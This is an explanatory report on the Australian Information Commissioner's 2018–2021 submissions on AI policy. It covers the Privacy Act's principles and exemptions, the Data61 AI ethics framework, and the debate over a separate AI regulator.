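# The Australian privacy regulator's early submissions on AI policy, 2019 to 2021

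## The privacy regulator, the Privacy Act and the first AI submission of 2018

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is Australia's federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information. Parliament set it up in 2010. It enforces the Privacy Act 1988, the federal law on how government agencies and businesses handle information about people, and advises other public bodies on policies that affect privacy. It gives much of this advice in submissions, which are written responses to public consultations. A submission records the regulator's view and may persuade the body that asked for it, but it is not binding. Only Parliament can amend the Privacy Act, and the OAIC's recommendations do not themselves create new duties for companies that use AI.

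The OAIC made several submissions on AI policy before generative AI came into wide use. Four matter most, and the OAIC's *Submissions*, its own running list, records their dates:

- 19 October 2018, to the Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC) on its Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper
- 19 June 2019, to the AHRC on a white paper about AI governance that it wrote with the World Economic Forum
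- 24 June 2019, to the federal industry department and Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, on a draft AI ethics framework
- 6 July 2020, to the AHRC on its Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper

### Who had to comply with the Privacy Act

The Act bound only federal agencies when it began in 1989. Amendments passed in 2000 extended it to parts of the private sector, and since 2014 agencies and businesses have followed a single set of 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). A body that must follow them is called an APP entity. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Act Review Issues Paper* (2020), which opened a government review of the Act, gives the fullest official account of the law before its later amendments.

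The APPs protect personal information, meaning information or an opinion about a person who is identified or reasonably identifiable. The information or opinion need not be true, so a mistaken prediction about someone can qualify. Sensitive information, a subset that includes health, genetic and biometric data, gets stronger protection. The limits of the definition of personal information were unclear. In the Grubb case of 2017, the Full Federal Court held that the telecommunications metadata in dispute was not "about" the customer who wanted to see it, and so was not personal information. Whether an IP address or a device identifier counted therefore depended on the facts of each case.

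The exemptions left a larger gap. A business with an annual turnover of $3 million or less generally fell outside the Act, and the OAIC's *Small business* guidance still gives that threshold. Some small businesses had to comply whatever their turnover, including health service providers, businesses that trade in personal information and federal government contractors. *Part 4 exemptions* (2020), part of the OAIC's response to the government review, put 95.2% of Australia's 2,375,753 active businesses at or below the threshold on 30 June 2019. The share that was exempt was lower, because the count includes small businesses that the Act covers regardless of turnover and about 650 that had opted in. The exemption still prevented the OAIC from investigating some serious cases. In one, a small business disclosed the personal information of someone in a family violence dispute to the offender,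 and the person feared for their safety.

Private employers were also exempt for acts directly related to a current or former employment relationship and to an employee record, even if the record contained health or other sensitive information. Federal agencies did not have this exemption, so the Act still protected public servants' records. The exemption did not cover unsuccessful job applicants, which matters for hiring software. In 2019 a Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, narrowed it further by holding that it applied only once a record existed. The case concerned a worker who lost his job after refusing to have his fingerprints scanned. Because no record of the scan existed yet, he still had the right to withhold consent. Registered political parties, and media organisations engaged in journalism, had separate exemptions.

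### How the principles work, and how the OAIC enforces them

The APPs cover each stage of handling personal information. APP 1 requires an entity to manage information openly and to have systems for complying with the APPs. APP 2 lets people deal with the entity anonymously or under a pseudonym unless an exception applies. APPs 3 to 5 govern collection. An entity may collect only what its functions or activities reasonably require, and must take reasonable steps to tell people its identity and why it is collecting their information. APPs 6 to 9 govern use and disclosure, including direct marketing and overseas transfers. APP 10 concerns accuracy. APP 11 requires reasonable security, and the destruction or de-identification of information the entity no longer needs. APPs 12 and 13 let people see and correct the information an entity holds about them.

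Consent plays a limited part in this scheme. An entity generally needs it to collect sensitive information, but not other personal information. Under APP 6, the entity may use the information for the purpose for which it was collected (the primary purpose). It may also use it for a secondary purpose if the person would reasonably expect that use and the two purposes are related (directly related, for sensitive information). Any other use requires consent or another exception, such as the one for law enforcement.

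The APPs are general and leave much to judgment, but an APP code can make them more specific. A code is an enforceable instrument under the Act that sets out how to comply with one or more of the APPs, or adds duties consistent with them. It can cover acts that would otherwise be exempt, and it can apply to a single industry or to entities that use a specified kind of technology. The OAIC therefore already had a legal route to binding privacy rules for AI in 2018, though codes were rare. As of October 2020, the Attorney-General's Department counted only two in force, one for federal agencies and one for market and social research.

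The Commissioner's enforcement powers range in severity from assessments to court-ordered civil penalties. An assessment is a check on how entities handle information. In July 2018, the regulator surveyed the privacy policies of 20 finance-sector users of a national identity-checking service (OAIC, 2019). The Commissioner can also investigate, either in response to a complaint or on the Commissioner's own initiative. The Commissioner must first try to conciliate a complaint if a settlement looks reasonably possible. If the complaint is not settled, the Commissioner may make a determination, a formal finding that can specify corrective steps and compensation. To enforce a determination, the complainant or the Commissioner must go to a federal court, which hears the matter afresh. For serious or repeated interferences with privacy, the Commissioner could ask the court for a civil penalty of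 up to $2.1 million against a company.

Formal rulings were rare. The OAIC received 3,306 privacy complaints in 2018–19, and the Commissioner made three determinations. The Act favours conciliation, and an early resolution team closed nearly two thirds of complaints, so the low number of determinations is not in itself a sign of failure. But private settlements do little to clarify what the principles mean. Individuals could not sue for compensation under the Act, and no court considered the civil penalty provision until the Commissioner brought a case against Facebook in March 2020. Companies therefore had few decisions to consult when working out how APP 6 applied to a machine-learning system.

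### The Human Rights and Technology project

The first AI submission responded to a consultation by the Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC), the national human rights institution. Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow led the AHRC's Human Rights and Technology project, which formally began with a conference in Sydney on 24 July 2018 and the release of its *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018).

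The AHRC asked how Australian law should protect human rights in "AI-informed decision making". The term covers decisions ranging from those in which a person weighs an AI output alongside other considerations to those made by a system with little or no human involvement. The AHRC also asked where the law had gaps, what Australia could learn from other countries, and whether self-regulation, "regulation by design" or a new national organisation should supplement legislation.

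Much of the AHRC's concern was that if nobody can see how an algorithm reached a decision, a person who suspects discrimination may be unable to prove it, and bias against a whole group may go unnoticed. Its main example was COMPAS, a tool that some American judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica analysed about 5,000 defendants in one Florida county and found that, among those who committed no further crime, COMPAS had rated African Americans as medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white defendants. The developer said its assessment was fair but would not disclose the algorithm.

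The Australian Human Rights Commission also described a choice between principles-based law and detailed rules, citing the APPs as an example of the first. Principles can adapt as technology changes, though people may dispute what they require. Detailed rules give more certainty but leave gaps that companies can exploit.

### The regulator's starting position

The OAIC favoured principles in its *Submission on Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), in which Commissioner Angelene Falk argued that technology-neutral principles stay relevant as AI and data analytics develop. She listed seven effects that AI may have on privacy and called the APPs "a foundation to address many of these challenges", pointing in particular to their requirements on transparency, data quality and access. She tied only the accuracy problem to a numbered principle, APP 10. The Act addresses some of the seven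 effects better than others.

| Effect of AI on privacy | Most relevant principles | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data from many sources, including third parties | APPs 3 and 5 | A collector may have no means of contacting the person |
| Generating new information, or "collection via creation" | APPs 3 and 5 | Entities may struggle to tell when an inference becomes personal information |
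| Making inferences from data that may be inaccurate | APP 10 | The duty is to take reasonable steps, and errors can survive them |
| Embedding bias in decisions | APP 10, in part | Accurate records can still reflect past discrimination |
| Using insights for new, unanticipated purposes | APP 6 | A broadly worded primary purpose can cover many later uses |
| Limited transparency about algorithms | APPs 1, 5 and 12 | None expressly requires an explanation of a decision's logic |
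| Keeping data longer in case it proves useful | APP 11 | An entity may de-identify the data and keep it |

The Privacy Act deals least well with bias. APP 10 is about the quality of information, whereas the COMPAS dispute was about how errors fell across racial groups, which is more a matter for discrimination law than privacy law. The Act deals better with collection by creation. If a retailer infers from purchases that a customer is ill, the law treats the inference as a new collection of sensitive information, so the retailer would ordinarily need consent. But the customer is unlikely to know that the inference exists.

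The OAIC recommended that organisations running data analytics take two precautions at the planning stage. The first was privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a project from the start. The second was a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a systematic study of a project's effects on privacy, with recommendations for reducing them. The OAIC also advised organisations to collect less data and to use de-identified data where possible.

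De-identified data falls outside the definition of personal information, so it is largely outside the APPs. The OAIC described de-identification as "a risk management exercise, not an exact science", in which the risk of re-identification must be very low in the setting where people will access the data. A dataset might therefore count as de-identified in a secure laboratory but not on a public website. European law is stricter and excludes data only if it has been irreversibly anonymised. The Australian test allows more research, but it relies on a judgment that can become outdated as other datasets appear. The AHRC had already raised the re-identification of supposedly anonymous Medicare records.

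The OAIC was also considering trust marks, which are seals showing consumers that an organisation meets a standard. Australia's Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, had proposed a voluntary "Turing Stamp" for ethical AI, reasoning that customers would pay extra for certified products. A voluntary mark would do little about companies that chose not to apply. The OAIC saw some value in a mark where data practices are too complicated for most people to judge, and it was following schemes in Singapore, New Zealand and the European Union, but it did not recommend one for Australia.

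### The trouble with notice and consent

The OAIC named transparency, choice and control as central themes of the Privacy Act, but its 2017 community survey suggests that people had trouble making use of any of them. In the survey, 69% of Australians were more concerned about their online privacy than five years earlier, and 58% had decided not to deal with an organisation because of privacy concerns. Yet only 29% normally read online privacy policies, and 58% did not know they could ask to see the information an organisation held about them.

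Length is one likely reason. The OAIC cited a median privacy policy length of 3,413 words, which takes nearly 14 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The figure came from only 20 websites, according to Computerworld's *Website privacy policies too long says privacy commissioner*, and the longest policy among them ran to 18,000 words. Most of the websites belonged to large organisations. Mondaq's *OAIC assessment reminder of privacy obligations of organisations* (2015) dates the findings to May 2015, so they were three years old when the OAIC cited them.

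Even so, the figures weaken the case for any approach that relies on notice and consent. Under the OAIC's guidelines, valid consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and the person must have the capacity to give it. Consent from someone who has not read the policy will often not be informed. AI makes this worse, because an organisation cannot give notice of a purpose it has not yet thought of. It could describe its purposes very broadly, but that would not inform the reader.

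In 2018 the OAIC proposed better notices, in the form of short prompts at the moment of collection, videos, privacy dashboards and layered policies. The regulator's 2020 survey, which the Attorney-General's Department cited, offers some support for this, since 64% of people who read a policy then acted on it, for example by changing a setting or declining the service. But clearer notices do not help when a person never deals with the company that holds the data. The parts of the Act least undermined by this evidence are the duties that apply whether or not anyone reads a notice, such as the limits on collection and the requirements for accuracy and security.

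The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 25 May 2018, went further than Australian law by giving people specific rights over automated decisions. The OAIC described these rights but did not ask for Australian equivalents. It said it was monitoring the new law to see whether any parts "could be replicated in the Australian context". In October 2018 the OAIC considered the Privacy Act a strong basis for protecting personal information and proposed no amendments. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* (2026) gives 10 December 2026, eight years later, as the start date for a duty only to disclose automated decision-making.

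## The 2019 submission on Data61's AI ethics framework

The OAIC's first AI submission described the Privacy Act in general terms. Its June 2019 submission went into more detail, partly because the paper it was answering got some of the law wrong. The federal industry department had funded Data61 to draft an ethics framework for civilian AI, and CSIRO (2019) released the draft on 5 April to start a national conversation. Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed eight principles:

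- Net benefits: an AI system's benefits to people must exceed its costs.
- Do no harm: nobody should design civilian AI to harm or deceive people.
- Legal compliance: the system must comply with all relevant laws.
- Privacy protection: the system must keep "private data" confidential and prevent harmful data breaches.
- Fairness: the system must not discriminate unfairly.
- Transparency and explainability: people must know when an algorithm affects them and what information it uses.
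- Contestability: people must have an efficient way to challenge an algorithm's use or output.
- Accountability: the people and organisations behind an algorithm must be identifiable and answer for its effects.

The principles came with a toolkit of nine measures: impact assessments, internal or external review, risk assessments, best practice guidelines, industry standards, collaboration with academics, monitoring, avenues of appeal, and public consultation. All of this was voluntary. Dawson and colleagues said they were not giving legal guidance and that an ethics framework could not ensure safe AI on its own. Some of the people they consulted feared that heavy regulation would drive innovation offshore and favour multinationals over smaller Australian companies.

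Data61's discussion of privacy centred on consent. It called protecting the consent process "fundamental to protecting privacy", and its main example was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a Facebook app harvested data from its users' friends. In Data61's sample risk assessment, a project could get the lowest rating for legal risk if people had consented to the use of their data and the law was familiar. It got the highest if it used large quantities of private data without consent or clear legal precedent. These ratings are a poor guide to the Privacy Act, because consent plays only a limited part in it.

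### Correcting the description of the law

The OAIC replied on 24 June 2019, more than three weeks after the closing date and five days after its submission on the AHRC's white paper. The OAIC (2019) warned that the discussion paper did not always describe the Privacy Act accurately, and that this could confuse organisations trying to follow the framework.

The OAIC also corrected some terms. It asked for "personal information" in place of "personal data", because the APPs apply only to information that meets the Act's definition, and it wanted future reports to treat sensitive information as a separate class. Salinger Privacy (2019), a consultancy that led a joint submission by privacy specialists, also objected to the phrase "private data", because privacy law covers even information anyone can look up and the phrase might lead developers to ignore their duties when handling it.

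The OAIC also restated when an organisation must tell people about a data breach. Three conditions have to be met:

- Someone has gained unauthorised access to personal information or disclosed it without authority, or the organisation has lost it.
- Serious harm to at least one person is likely.
- The organisation has not been able to prevent that likely harm by acting on the breach.

Dawson and colleagues had written that the duty to notify arose whenever unauthorised access or disclosure "may cause harm". This set the threshold too low, because the harm must be serious and likely, and it left out lost information. If an employee leaves a laptop full of customer files on a train, the duty may arise even if nothing suggests anyone has opened them. The employer may not have to notify anyone if it wipes the laptop remotely in time.

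On security, the OAIC thought the framework relied too heavily on protecting computer systems. APP 11 also calls for measures such as access controls and physical security, and for the destruction or de-identification of information that an organisation no longer needs. The OAIC's breach statistics show why. Malicious or criminal attacks caused 59% of the 242 breaches that organisations reported between April and June 2018, but human error caused another 36%, and encryption does little to stop an employee sending a file to the wrong person. (A chart in the discussion paper had these two percentages the wrong way round.)

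### Why consent was not enough

The OAIC accepted that consent matters but gave two reasons for not building a framework around it. An organisation can have a person's consent and still break the law, for example by collecting information it does not need. Valid consent is also hard to obtain for AI tools that people struggle to understand. Salinger Privacy went further, calling consent "the exception to the rule" and noting that data scientists often start with no fixed idea of what they will find.

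The OAIC asked Data61 to consider the other factors that permit or prevent the use of personal information. It listed five principles common to many privacy laws, which draw on 1980 guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Data protection principle | What it requires | Where it appears in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect only what the organisation's functions or activities reasonably require | APP 3 |
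| Purpose specification and use limitation | Tell people the purpose, and generally keep to it | APPs 5 and 6 |
| Openness and accountability | Be open about handling personal information, and answer for complying with the principles | APPs 1 and 5 |
| Data quality | Keep information relevant, accurate, complete and up to date for its purpose | APPs 3 and 10 |
| Individual participation | Let people see their information and have errors corrected | APPs 12 and 13 |

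The OAIC suggested that openness could help with opaque algorithms, and that data quality and individual participation could help with bad training data or bad predictions. If algorithms needed to be more transparent than the Act already required, the government could strengthen APPs 1 and 5. The Commissioner could also approve enforceable APP codes. This way, Australia could add duties for AI to its existing privacy law without a separate AI statute.

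### Training data, inferences and explanations

The June submission contained little detail on how the principles apply when a company trains a model. The OAIC provided much of that detail in its August 2019 submission to Standards Australia, the national standards body, which was consulting on AI standards.

The submission's most important point was that using personal information to train a model is a secondary use unless the organisation collected the information in order to process it with AI. That use may breach APP 6 if no exception applies. For example, a hospital collects records to treat patients and a phone company collects them to connect calls, and neither purpose includes machine learning. Salinger Privacy had made the same argument in May. It thought research exceptions were the most likely legal route for developers, but these are narrow and involve ethics committees.

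The OAIC also explained that when a tool infers something new about a person (collection by creation), the organisation must ask whether it could lawfully have collected that information under APP 3. If not, it must destroy or de-identify the information. However, some AI tools may be able to re-identify people in de-identified data that an organisation had considered safe.

The OAIC said an organisation that uses a tool to make automated decisions should be able to tell a person what information and other factors the tool used, how much weight each factor had, and how the tool reached the decision. It suggested that a standard could set the minimum for these explanations, though meeting a standard would not prove that an organisation had complied with the Act. The OAIC noted that European law required "meaningful information about the logic involved" for certain automated decisions, but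 it did not claim that the APPs already gave people a right to the explanation it described.

### A constructed example: a lender's credit model

In a hypothetical example, a lender with a turnover well above $3 million holds application forms, repayment histories and bank statements from 200,000 past customers. It wants to use them to train a model that predicts which new applicants will default. The example does not cover the Act's separate rules for credit reporting.

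APP 3 limits what the lender can collect. The lender reasonably needs an applicant's income and debts, but probably not their phone contacts, even if a data scientist suspects that these predict default. APP 3 also applies to new information the model produces. The lender could probably justify collecting a default score for a named applicant. But if the model infers a chronic illness from pharmacy payments, the lender has created sensitive information and would ordinarily need consent. Without consent, it must destroy or de-identify the inference.

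Under APP 5, the lender must take reasonable steps to tell people why it is collecting their information. Its old notices gave the purpose as assessing and managing the customer's own loan. It can mention model training in its notice to new applicants, but past customers never saw that notice.

APP 6 is therefore the main obstacle. The lender could ask all 200,000 people for consent, but many would not reply, and those who did might not be typical borrowers. It could instead argue that training is related to the original purpose and that customers would reasonably expect it, since lenders have always learned from past loans. A customer might answer that she expected the lender to use her bank statements only to assess her, not to assess other people. The OAIC did not settle this kind of dispute, but said that organisations relying on an exception might have to think carefully about how to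 demonstrate consent or reasonable expectation. The lender could also de-identify the records first, but a full bank statement is so distinctive that removing the name may not be enough.

APP 10 requires reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. If a processing error makes a customer appear to have missed three payments, the mistake could affect both the training data and her next application. The OAIC therefore suggested standards for how often a person should check the data and the model's decisions. These checks would not remove bias from accurate records of unfair lending.

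APP 11 requires stronger security as the lender pools more data. It also requires the lender to destroy or de-identify records once it has no permitted purpose for them, so whether it can keep records of closed accounts for retraining depends partly on whether APP 6 permits that use.

If the lender then refuses the customer a new loan, she can use APP 12 to ask for the information it holds about her, subject to exceptions, and APP 13 to have the record of missed payments corrected. Neither principle expressly entitles her to know how the model weighed each factor, or to a new decision once the record is corrected.

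### Impact assessments, certification and European rights

A PIA would probably reveal most of these problems before the lender trained anything, but the lender would not have to do one. A binding code requires federal agencies to do a PIA for every "high privacy risk" project, and the OAIC thought federal AI projects that relied on personal information were likely to qualify. It only advised private organisations, writing in June that they "may also want to consider" a PIA and in August, more firmly, that they "should also consider" one.

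The OAIC also supported a scheme for third-party audit or certification. This went further than its position in 2018, when it saw some value in trust marks but did not recommend one. A qualified auditor would examine how an organisation handled personal information and give consumers evidence they could not gather themselves. The OAIC thought this would shift some of the burden from individuals to organisations. As with trust marks, however, it would do so only for organisations that volunteered.

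The OAIC's position on European law had moved too. In 2018 it was only monitoring the GDPR. It now suggested that the government consider adopting some GDPR rights where Australian law had gaps, and it named several candidates:

- the right to have personal information erased
- rights concerning profiling and automated decisions, including the right to know about automated decisions that affect you
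- compulsory impact assessments for certain high-risk projects
- an express duty to build in data protection by design and by default

This was a request for further study, and the OAIC did not propose any wording for the law. Dawson and colleagues had already raised a practical problem with erasure, which is that it may be hard to enforce once a developer has trained a model on the data. Salinger Privacy thought they had overstated the issue, because the European right is not absolute and Australian law already requires organisations to delete or de-identify information they no longer need. (It attributed that duty to APP 12, but it is in APP 11.)

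The OAIC wanted Australia's framework to fit with work overseas because personal information crosses borders. It pointed Data61 to the OECD's AI recommendations, which Australia had signed on 22 May 2019, and to a 2018 declaration by the international conference of privacy commissioners. It also listed Hong Kong's ethical accountability framework, Singapore's proposed model framework, a European expert group's guidelines on trustworthy AI, and European guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR. Of these documents, only the GDPR guidelines explained rights that people could already enforce in law.

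### Critics who wanted more

A former deputy privacy commissioner of New South Wales helped write the Salinger Privacy submission, and its supporters included Malcolm Crompton, Australia's Privacy Commissioner from 1999 to 2004. Salinger Privacy found many of the same errors as the OAIC but criticised them more harshly, calling the risk assessment "seriously misleading". Dawson and colleagues had concluded from Cambridge Analytica that following the letter of the law might not be enough. Salinger Privacy replied that regulators in Britain and Canada had found Facebook broke the law. It wanted the framework to describe the law correctly and then address harms the law didn't cover, such as a company singling someone out for worse treatment without knowing who they are.

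Roger Clarke, a consultant and visiting professor who also supported that submission, urged the government not to adopt the framework. In *Submission re AI Report*, Clarke (2019) compared the draft with 50 principles he had distilled from about 30 earlier documents. He found 12 of them in it, or 24%, against 74% for the European expert group's guidelines. The score depends on his own list and gives every item equal weight, so it measures coverage better than quality. Clarke considered self-regulation inadequate, but he also thought the problems were too poorly understood for detailed legislation. He preferred co-regulation, in which industry helps write rules that the law then enforces. APP codes can work similarly, so Clarke and the OAIC were closer on method than his tone suggests. They differed on the Act, which he thought had far too many exemptions and loopholes.

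In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's Paper Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the digital rights group Access Now argued for human rights. It objected to putting net benefits first, because a system could then harm a few people badly if it helped enough others. It wanted binding legislation, an affirmative right to privacy and a data protection law like the GDPR. It also criticised the Privacy Act for lacking a general consent requirement, whereas the OAIC and Salinger Privacy thought consent already received too much attention. Access Now has a point about choice, since a person may object to a use that the Act allows. But the evidence on unread privacy policies suggests that under a wider consent rule, people would often agree to uses they didn't understand.

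The Consumer Policy Research Centre took a middle position in its *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation and Science*, supporting an ethics framework combined with stronger consumer protection law.

### How people expected to challenge decisions

The OAIC wrote little about contestability in its June submission, but many other submitters discussed it. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) examined what those submitters meant by it. The department had received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. Lyons read all 116 and searched for terms such as "appeal", "redress" and "compensation", which appeared in 65 of them. She then coded the relevant passages and grouped them into themes.

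The submitters disagreed about whether contestability was a principle in its own right or a means to something else, such as accountability. Most imagined using the processes that already exist for human decisions, with an internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Few considered designing AI systems with a built-in way for people to challenge them. Many wanted an enforceable right, and the Law Council of Australia argued that contestability meant little without one. Weatherall, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Submission in response to the Data61 Discussion Paper*, wanted responsibility for a bad decision to fall on those with "the power to do something about the problem", or the power to compensate the person harmed.

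Many submitters said that people need an explanation before they can challenge a decision, but few said what it should contain. The OAIC's August list of factors, weights and reasoning was more specific than most. Lyons and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was not representative of the public. Only four of the 65 submissions came from community organisations, so the study provides little evidence of what people affected by automated decisions want.

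Lyons and colleagues also doubted that individual appeals alone could protect people. Their example was robodebt, the Australian government's automated system for raising welfare debts. A tribunal overturned some people's debts, but the government kept using the system and only conceded that it was unlawful after a class action.

### The final principles

On 7 November 2019, the Australian Government replaced the draft with *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*. The draft privacy principle had required any system to ensure "people's private data is protected and kept confidential" and to prevent harmful breaches. Under the final version, AI systems should "respect and uphold privacy rights" throughout their lifecycle, and should protect and secure data.

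The new principle is broader because it covers privacy rights in general, not only confidentiality and breaches. It is also softer, using "should" in place of "must". It drops the phrase "private data" but does not replace it with "personal information". The accompanying explanation calls for proper governance of the data that a system uses and generates, and for continuing checks that its inferences are sound. It does not mention the APPs, consent or secondary use.

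The attention to the whole lifecycle matches the OAIC's advice, but the OAIC may not have caused it, since other submitters had made similar criticisms and the department also consulted outside experts. The government also dropped the net benefits principle and added one on human-centred values, which includes respect for human rights. Access Now had sought these changes, but its submission may not have caused them either. But the government left out a phrase Access Now had praised, which made people accountable for an algorithm's effects "even if the impacts are unintended".

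The final principles, like the draft, were voluntary. Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles* lists National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI as companies that had signed up to test them. Anna Johnston, the director of Salinger Privacy, complained that the principles' only suggestion for maintaining privacy was anonymisation, and that they did not address whether developers should be using personal data to train AI at all.

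## The submissions to the Human Rights Commission, 2019 to 2020

In January 2019, while Data61 was drafting principles for AI, the AHRC published a white paper on AI oversight with the World Economic Forum, an international organisation that brings together business and political leaders. In *Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership*, Davis, Farthing and colleagues (2019) asked whether Australia needed an organisation to lead on responsible innovation in AI. They called it the Responsible Innovation Organisation (RIO) and said it could be a new or existing body. The idea dated from at least August 2018, when the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Input Paper* (2018) for a separate AI study included a section on it.

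The case for the RIO was partly economic. Only 9% of Australia's listed companies were making sustained investments in AI, compared with 20% in the United States, and Davis and colleagues argued that discriminatory systems would destroy public trust and slow adoption further. The RIO could give companies tools for finding bias before launching a product and set a common benchmark that rewarded them for treating people fairly. Davis and colleagues wrote that submissions to the AHRC had consistently supported a new type of regulatory body. Their main example was the University of Technology Sydney, which wanted a Technology Assessment Office, but the university was also a partner in the AHRC's project.

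Davis and colleagues did not endorse a particular design, and the powers they suggested varied widely. The stronger powers would let the RIO write codes, fine companies for breaking them, compel companies to hand over evidence, and hear complaints about AI-assisted decisions. The weaker ones would let it evaluate data sets, collect examples of good practice and draft codes of ethics. The OAIC's answer depended on whether the RIO would have the stronger powers, which would make it a regulator, or only the weaker ones, which would make it an adviser.

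### The OAIC's reply of June 2019

The OAIC replied on 19 June 2019, more than three months after the closing date. It called the right to privacy "an enabler of other human rights" and argued that complying with privacy law can also reduce other harms, such as discrimination (OAIC 2019). This is sometimes true. An employer that never collects job applicants' health information cannot feed it into a hiring model. But collecting less information does not always make a system fairer. The employer's model could still use postcodes as a stand-in for race, and a developer may need to know people's race to check whether a model treats racial groups differently.

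The OAIC saw value in an organisation that led research, coordinated work across government and industry, and acted as a centre of expertise for regulators. It opposed giving that organisation regulatory powers that overlapped with the OAIC's own. The first column of the table lists the powers the OAIC named.

| Power the OAIC already had | Similar power suggested for the RIO | What the RIO could have added |
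|---|---|---|
| Assess whether entities comply with the APPs | Monitor compliance with codes or standards | Checks on AI that uses no personal information |
| Receive complaints and investigate breaches of the APPs | Hear complaints about AI-assisted decisions and order remedies | Remedies for harmful decisions that do not breach the APPs |
| Make APP codes and guidelines | Write standards, codes or regulations for data governance | Rules on matters other than privacy |
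| Examine proposed laws that may affect privacy, and research data processing and technology | Advise government on data governance law and policy | Advice on buying AI systems |

The OAIC warned that overlap with the RIO could cause duplication and inconsistency, and leave people unsure of their rights. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant because of an error in her records. She could complain to the OAIC about the error and to the RIO about the decision, and the two might disagree. The bank might also have to follow two codes on the same data.

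The OAIC had an interest in the answer, since a second regulator would have taken over some of its responsibilities. Two regulators can also share a scheme if Parliament divides the work clearly. The OAIC works alongside the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) on the Consumer Data Right, which lets customers tell a business to transfer their data to another accredited company. The OAIC regulates privacy and handles most complaints, and since July 2020 consumers have been able to complain to both regulators through one website. The OAIC's objection was therefore strongest against a RIO with loosely defined powers, and the white paper did not define its powers. The OAIC asked for clarity about scope, because the RIO seemed likely to cover other innovations as well as AI.

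### The British model

The OAIC suggested that Australia look at the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which Davis and colleagues had also cited. The British government announced the centre in November 2017 to help make AI and data-driven technology safe and ethical. The CDEI gathered evidence from regulators, academics, businesses and the public, but it was not a regulator. A similar Australian body could give several agencies technical help without any of them losing powers. The OAIC wanted existing regulators to be closely involved in the new body's work, and pointed to its own collaboration with Data61 on a guide to de-identification.

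In a November 2020 review, the CDEI recommended that Britain's equality regulator make sure it could investigate algorithmic discrimination. Australia's *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) quoted this recommendation. Under this model, the CDEI could identify the gap and propose technical support, but it could not investigate anyone itself. It suggested, among other things, that the equality regulator move resources from other work.

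### Could existing law make AI accountable?

The OAIC's central claim was that there was "scope within the existing regulatory framework, with appropriate adjustments" to increase accountability for AI and oversee it effectively. The adjustments it had in mind were the changes it suggested to Data61 five days later, including possible new rights based on the GDPR. Rights over automated decisions would have been a substantial change to Australian law. The OAIC thought the Privacy Act needed additions, and that Parliament should make them before building a second regulatory system alongside it.

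One advantage of this approach is that companies and the public would deal with one privacy regulator, whatever technology was involved. The OAIC argued that AI makes existing privacy problems worse but that these problems are not unique to AI. An inaccurate record, for example, can harm someone whether a clerk or a model relies on it. A law that applies to all technologies also avoids the need to define AI. A narrow definition might leave out a simple automated system for raising welfare debts, whereas APP 10 applies to any system that uses personal information. If more detail is needed, an APP code can add it without waiting for a new Act.

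The OAIC was also pursuing at least one large AI case. By October 2020, it and Britain's privacy regulator were using existing law to jointly investigate Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, over its use of biometric data and of data "scraped" from the internet.

The Act's exemptions are an obvious weakness. Salinger Privacy (2021) noted in December that a government discussion paper had still not directly proposed removing the four main ones. An APP code could have partly filled the gap, but nobody had written one for AI.

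The exemptions matter more because Australia has no national human rights act. The Australian Privacy Foundation, Queensland Council for Civil Liberties and Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Submission to the Human Rights and Technology Project* (2018) drew attention to this gap. The OAIC had said that the Privacy Act gives effect to the international right to privacy. If so, a worker whose employer falls within an exemption has that right under a treaty but may have little way to enforce it in Australia.

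Some harms don't involve personal information. A retailer could use anonymous sales data to raise prices in poorer suburbs without learning anything about an identifiable customer. Researchers at the UNSW Allens Hub, a centre for law and technology at the University of New South Wales, later argued that a statute about processing personal information could not deal with every harmful use of data, even if Australia matched the GDPR. They thought discrimination, consumer protection, human rights and competition law were also needed. This is a strong objection to relying on privacy law alone, but a weaker argument for a single AI regulator, because most of those areas already have their own regulators. In a later submission on AI guardrails, the OAIC similarly wrote that effective regulation would require coordination between bodies with different expertise.

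### The OAIC's resources

The OAIC needed enough staff to use its powers well. Its *Commissioner Briefs*, which staff prepared for a Senate hearing in October 2020, put its revenue for 2020–21 at about $23.3 million, almost the same as the year before. That money had to pay for freedom of information work as well as privacy. The government allowed an average of 124 staff, but the OAIC had only 112 on 1 October 2020.

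The OAIC's responsibilities had grown faster than its budget. It had received no extra money to run the data breach notification scheme, under which organisations reported 950 breaches in 2018–19, or to oversee privacy in COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app. It did receive $25.1 million over three years from 2019–20, mainly to handle privacy complaints faster and take action against online platforms. This money helped it close 3,366 privacy complaints in 2019–20, 15% more than the year before. It used contractors to expand its complaint teams and create a new team for formal determinations.

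Some cases still took years. In February 2014 the immigration department published a report that accidentally included personal information about people in detention. By November the regulator had found that the department broke the Privacy Act, but a complaint on behalf of the people affected was still open in October 2020. The lead complainant had died, and the Commissioner had chosen another member of the group to take over. A complaint about thousands of automated decisions could be harder, because investigators would also have to work out how the system made them.

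Funding also influenced what the OAIC checked. Most of its privacy assessments in 2019–20 had specific funding, either from the budget or through agreements with other agencies. Under one agreement, the Department of Home Affairs paid the OAIC to assess the department's own national facial recognition systems. Such agreements make audits possible, but they favour funded government projects over systems such as a private company's hiring model, which has no equivalent sponsor.

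This means that the "appropriate adjustments" had to include funding, which the OAIC's June submission did not discuss. It does not prove that Australia needed a new regulator, because a RIO would also have needed money and skilled staff, and the government could have given both to the OAIC.

### The AHRC's discussion paper

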